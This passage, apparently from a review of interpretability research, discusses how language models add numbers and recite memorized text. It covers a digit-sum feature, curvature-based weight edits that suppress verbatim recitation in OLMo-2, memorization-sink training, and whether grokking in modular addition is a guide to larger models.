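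The path for the last digit works like a memorized addition table for single digits. One feature responds to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, and it favors answers ending in 5. As in the other two accounts, no part of the model stores the whole answer to 36 + 59. Several partial answers narrow down the possibilities, and the complete answer appears only in the last layers. But some important features respond to sums that begin with particular digits, and waves with the four periods don't describe these features well.

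Whether the digit table counts as memorization depends on whether an example is a pair of last digits or a whole addition problem. A memorizing circuit fails on unseen examples. The table stores memorized digit sums, but it has only 100 entries, so it can cover every pair of last digits. The entry for 6 and 9 works for 36 + 59, 86 + 19 and every other sum with those endings, so the table can be part of a general method for adding larger numbers.

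The table also works outside arithmetic problems. The same feature was active in a list of astronomical measurements, where the model had to predict the end time of an observation that began at minute 6 and would last about 39 minutes. It was also active in a journal citation, where the model worked out the year from the volume number. When the researchers replaced it in the citation with the feature for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. A circuit that had stored particular sums as strings of text would not work in such different settings.

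The efficiency theory could explain why a model might combine a small table with a rule. Storing 100 entries may take less weight than computing them with a circuit, while storing 10,000 probably takes more. In the small transformers trained on arithmetic modulo 113, the memorizing and generalizing circuits were about equally efficient at several hundred to a thousand examples, but that threshold may not apply to a different task in a much larger network. None of these studies measured how much weight each method needs in a language model.

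### Suppressing recitation

For stored text, the most direct evidence of separation comes from editing the weights. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, removed weight directions chosen by their curvature, which measures how sharply the loss bends upward as the weights move along a direction. For a single memorized passage, some directions have very high curvature, because a small change can spoil the exact wording. But different passages depend on different directions, so the directions used for memorized passages have low average curvature across a large sample of text. For example, a direction with a curvature of 1,000 for one passage in a million and zero for the rest averages 0.001, while a direction with a curvature of 1 for every passage averages 1.

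Merullo and colleagues wrote each weight matrix as a sum of simple components,

$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\,u_i v_j^{\top},$$

where v<sub>j</sub> is a direction in the layer's input and u<sub>i</sub> is a direction in its output. They estimated the average curvature of each component by multiplying the average squared input along v<sub>j</sub> by the average squared gradient along u<sub>i</sub>. A component scores highly if many inputs use it and its output often affects the loss. They kept the highest-scoring components, up to 60% of the total curvature, and deleted the others. In OLMo-2 7B, an openly documented language model, they edited feed-forward weights in only three layers.

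Before the edit, the model could continue 99.9% of a set of memorized training passages exactly. Afterwards, it could continue 3.4%. Other abilities suffered less:

| Ability | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text provided | 93–99% |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
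| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

The results form a gradual scale instead of two groups. Even among facts, accuracy hardly changed for common relations, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% for a company's chief executive, one of the rarest. In one arithmetic problem, the edited model reasoned exactly as before but then gave 20 + 80 + 160 as 220 instead of 260.

Merullo and colleagues offer two explanations for the damage to arithmetic. The model may have memorized the sums, or it may calculate them using precise directions that few other tasks need. Their measure reflects how widely a direction is used in ordinary text, so it can't distinguish between these explanations. A perfect trigonometric adder would also have low average curvature if sums were rare in the sample. Measuring curvature on a sample made up mostly of arithmetic would help distinguish them. If the directions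 used for addition then scored highly across many different sums, they would be part of a shared method.

In a test closer to the experiments with small networks, Merullo and colleagues trained a vision transformer with 86 million parameters on photographs, 10% of which had random labels. After the edit, the network reproduced 3.5% of these random labels, down from 81.6%, and gave the true label for 66.5% of the mislabeled images, up from 10.5%. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. Liu and Lu had uncovered a hidden rule in a similar way by filtering frequencies, but they had to know that the rule used waves. Choosing directions by curvature doesn't require knowing the algorithm. Stronger weight decay during training typically sharpened the separation in these image networks.

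### Recitation depends on general language ability

Removing neurons works less well, at least when the stored text is ordinary prose. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) trained small language models on 20,000 children's stories, plus 100 stories repeated 128 times each. In a second version, they attached a string of random tokens to each repeated story. They then looked for the neurons responsible for the memorized text and switched them off.

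The better of two methods for finding these neurons made it possible to remove the random strings with little damage to the model. The ordinary stories were harder to remove, and trying to remove them did more harm to the model's predictions on new stories. The loss on repeated stories and on new ones had fallen together during training, so the model was probably using much of the same knowledge of language for both. A model can't use that knowledge to predict a random string, so random strings are a poor stand-in for most of the text that language models memorize. The same caution applies to random labels in modular addition.

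Ghosal and colleagues also proved, for a simplified linear model, that gradient descent doesn't reach the solution that keeps memorization separate. Gradient descent tends toward solutions with small weights, and reusing general features takes less weight than building new ones. In modular addition, this bias separates the two mechanisms by favoring the rule over the table of memorized answers, but here it can mix them because it favors storing text with the same features the rule uses.

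Larger pretrained models show a similar dependence. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) took copies of Pythia models from different points in training and continued training them on text with inserted passages. Later copies, which were presumably better at language, were more likely to memorize the passages word for word. One might expect the opposite if general ability and recitation simply competed for the same weights.

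These findings are compatible with the curvature edit's success. To recite a passage, a model probably needs both general features, which it uses for all text, and narrow directions that select that particular passage. Deleting the narrow directions stops the recitation, even though most of the mechanism remains. Deleting whole neurons also removes some of the general features. Small networks show the same distinction between neurons and directions, but their memorization and general rules are more completely separated. After the curvature edit, OLMo-2's perplexity on other text, a measure of how uncertain its predictions are, rose from 19.0 to 22.8. Merullo and colleagues expect that further training could bring back some of the memorized text.

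Training can be designed to keep memorization and general rules in separate neurons, though ordinary training evidently doesn't do this. Ghosal and colleagues gave each repeated text its own small set of neurons, which were active only when the model trained on that text. In models with up to 1.7 billion parameters, switching these neurons off removed more than half of the advantage that repeated texts had over new ones. Predictions on new text were still as good as a normally trained model's.

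### A guide to larger models or a special case?

Researchers now tend to treat the arithmetic work as an early demonstration. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of interpretability, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) place modular arithmetic among the "toy models" that preceded methods for extracting features from models with billions of parameters. They also report calls for interpretability research to make reproducible, falsifiable claims. Work on modular addition meets that standard unusually well because researchers can write down the algorithm and check it on every input.

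In the comment on the 2022 post, Nanda similarly says that the work's main contribution is showing that researchers can reverse-engineer a trained network, and that people overrate the algorithm itself and what grokking reveals about language models. Even a one-layer language model is much harder to interpret. Nanda also suspects that what people call "true reasoning" is a mixture of many circuits, each with its own transition, rather than something a model would suddenly grok.

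The strongest argument for treating the small networks as a guide to language models is that some of their mechanisms reappear there. Nanda called the techniques very specific to modular addition but hoped they would prove relevant to how language models add. About two and a half years after the original post, Kantamneni and Tegmark found numbers represented on circles, and sums of angles, in language models not trained specifically to add. The curvature edit likewise extends the label-noise results to a network far larger than any trained on modular addition.

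Modular addition is a better guide to the computations a language model might contain than to how the model acquires them. None of these studies shows a language model storing a set of sums and later replacing them with a rule, and Pythia's heuristics developed gradually, starting from the first checkpoint that could do arithmetic well. Grokking in small networks depends on repeated data, a training loss near zero and a gap between two kinds of circuit. Pretraining on text, taken as a whole, meets none of these conditions.

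Addition could still be an exception, because a model may see some common sums thousands of times. Researchers could check this using a model with public training text and early checkpoints, by counting how often each sum appears in the text and testing each checkpoint on common and rare sums. If the model at first answered only the common sums correctly, and removing the wave directions did not yet affect those answers, it would have started with a table of memorized sums. If accuracy on common and rare sums improved together and depended on the wave directions from the start, the model would not have started with a table.
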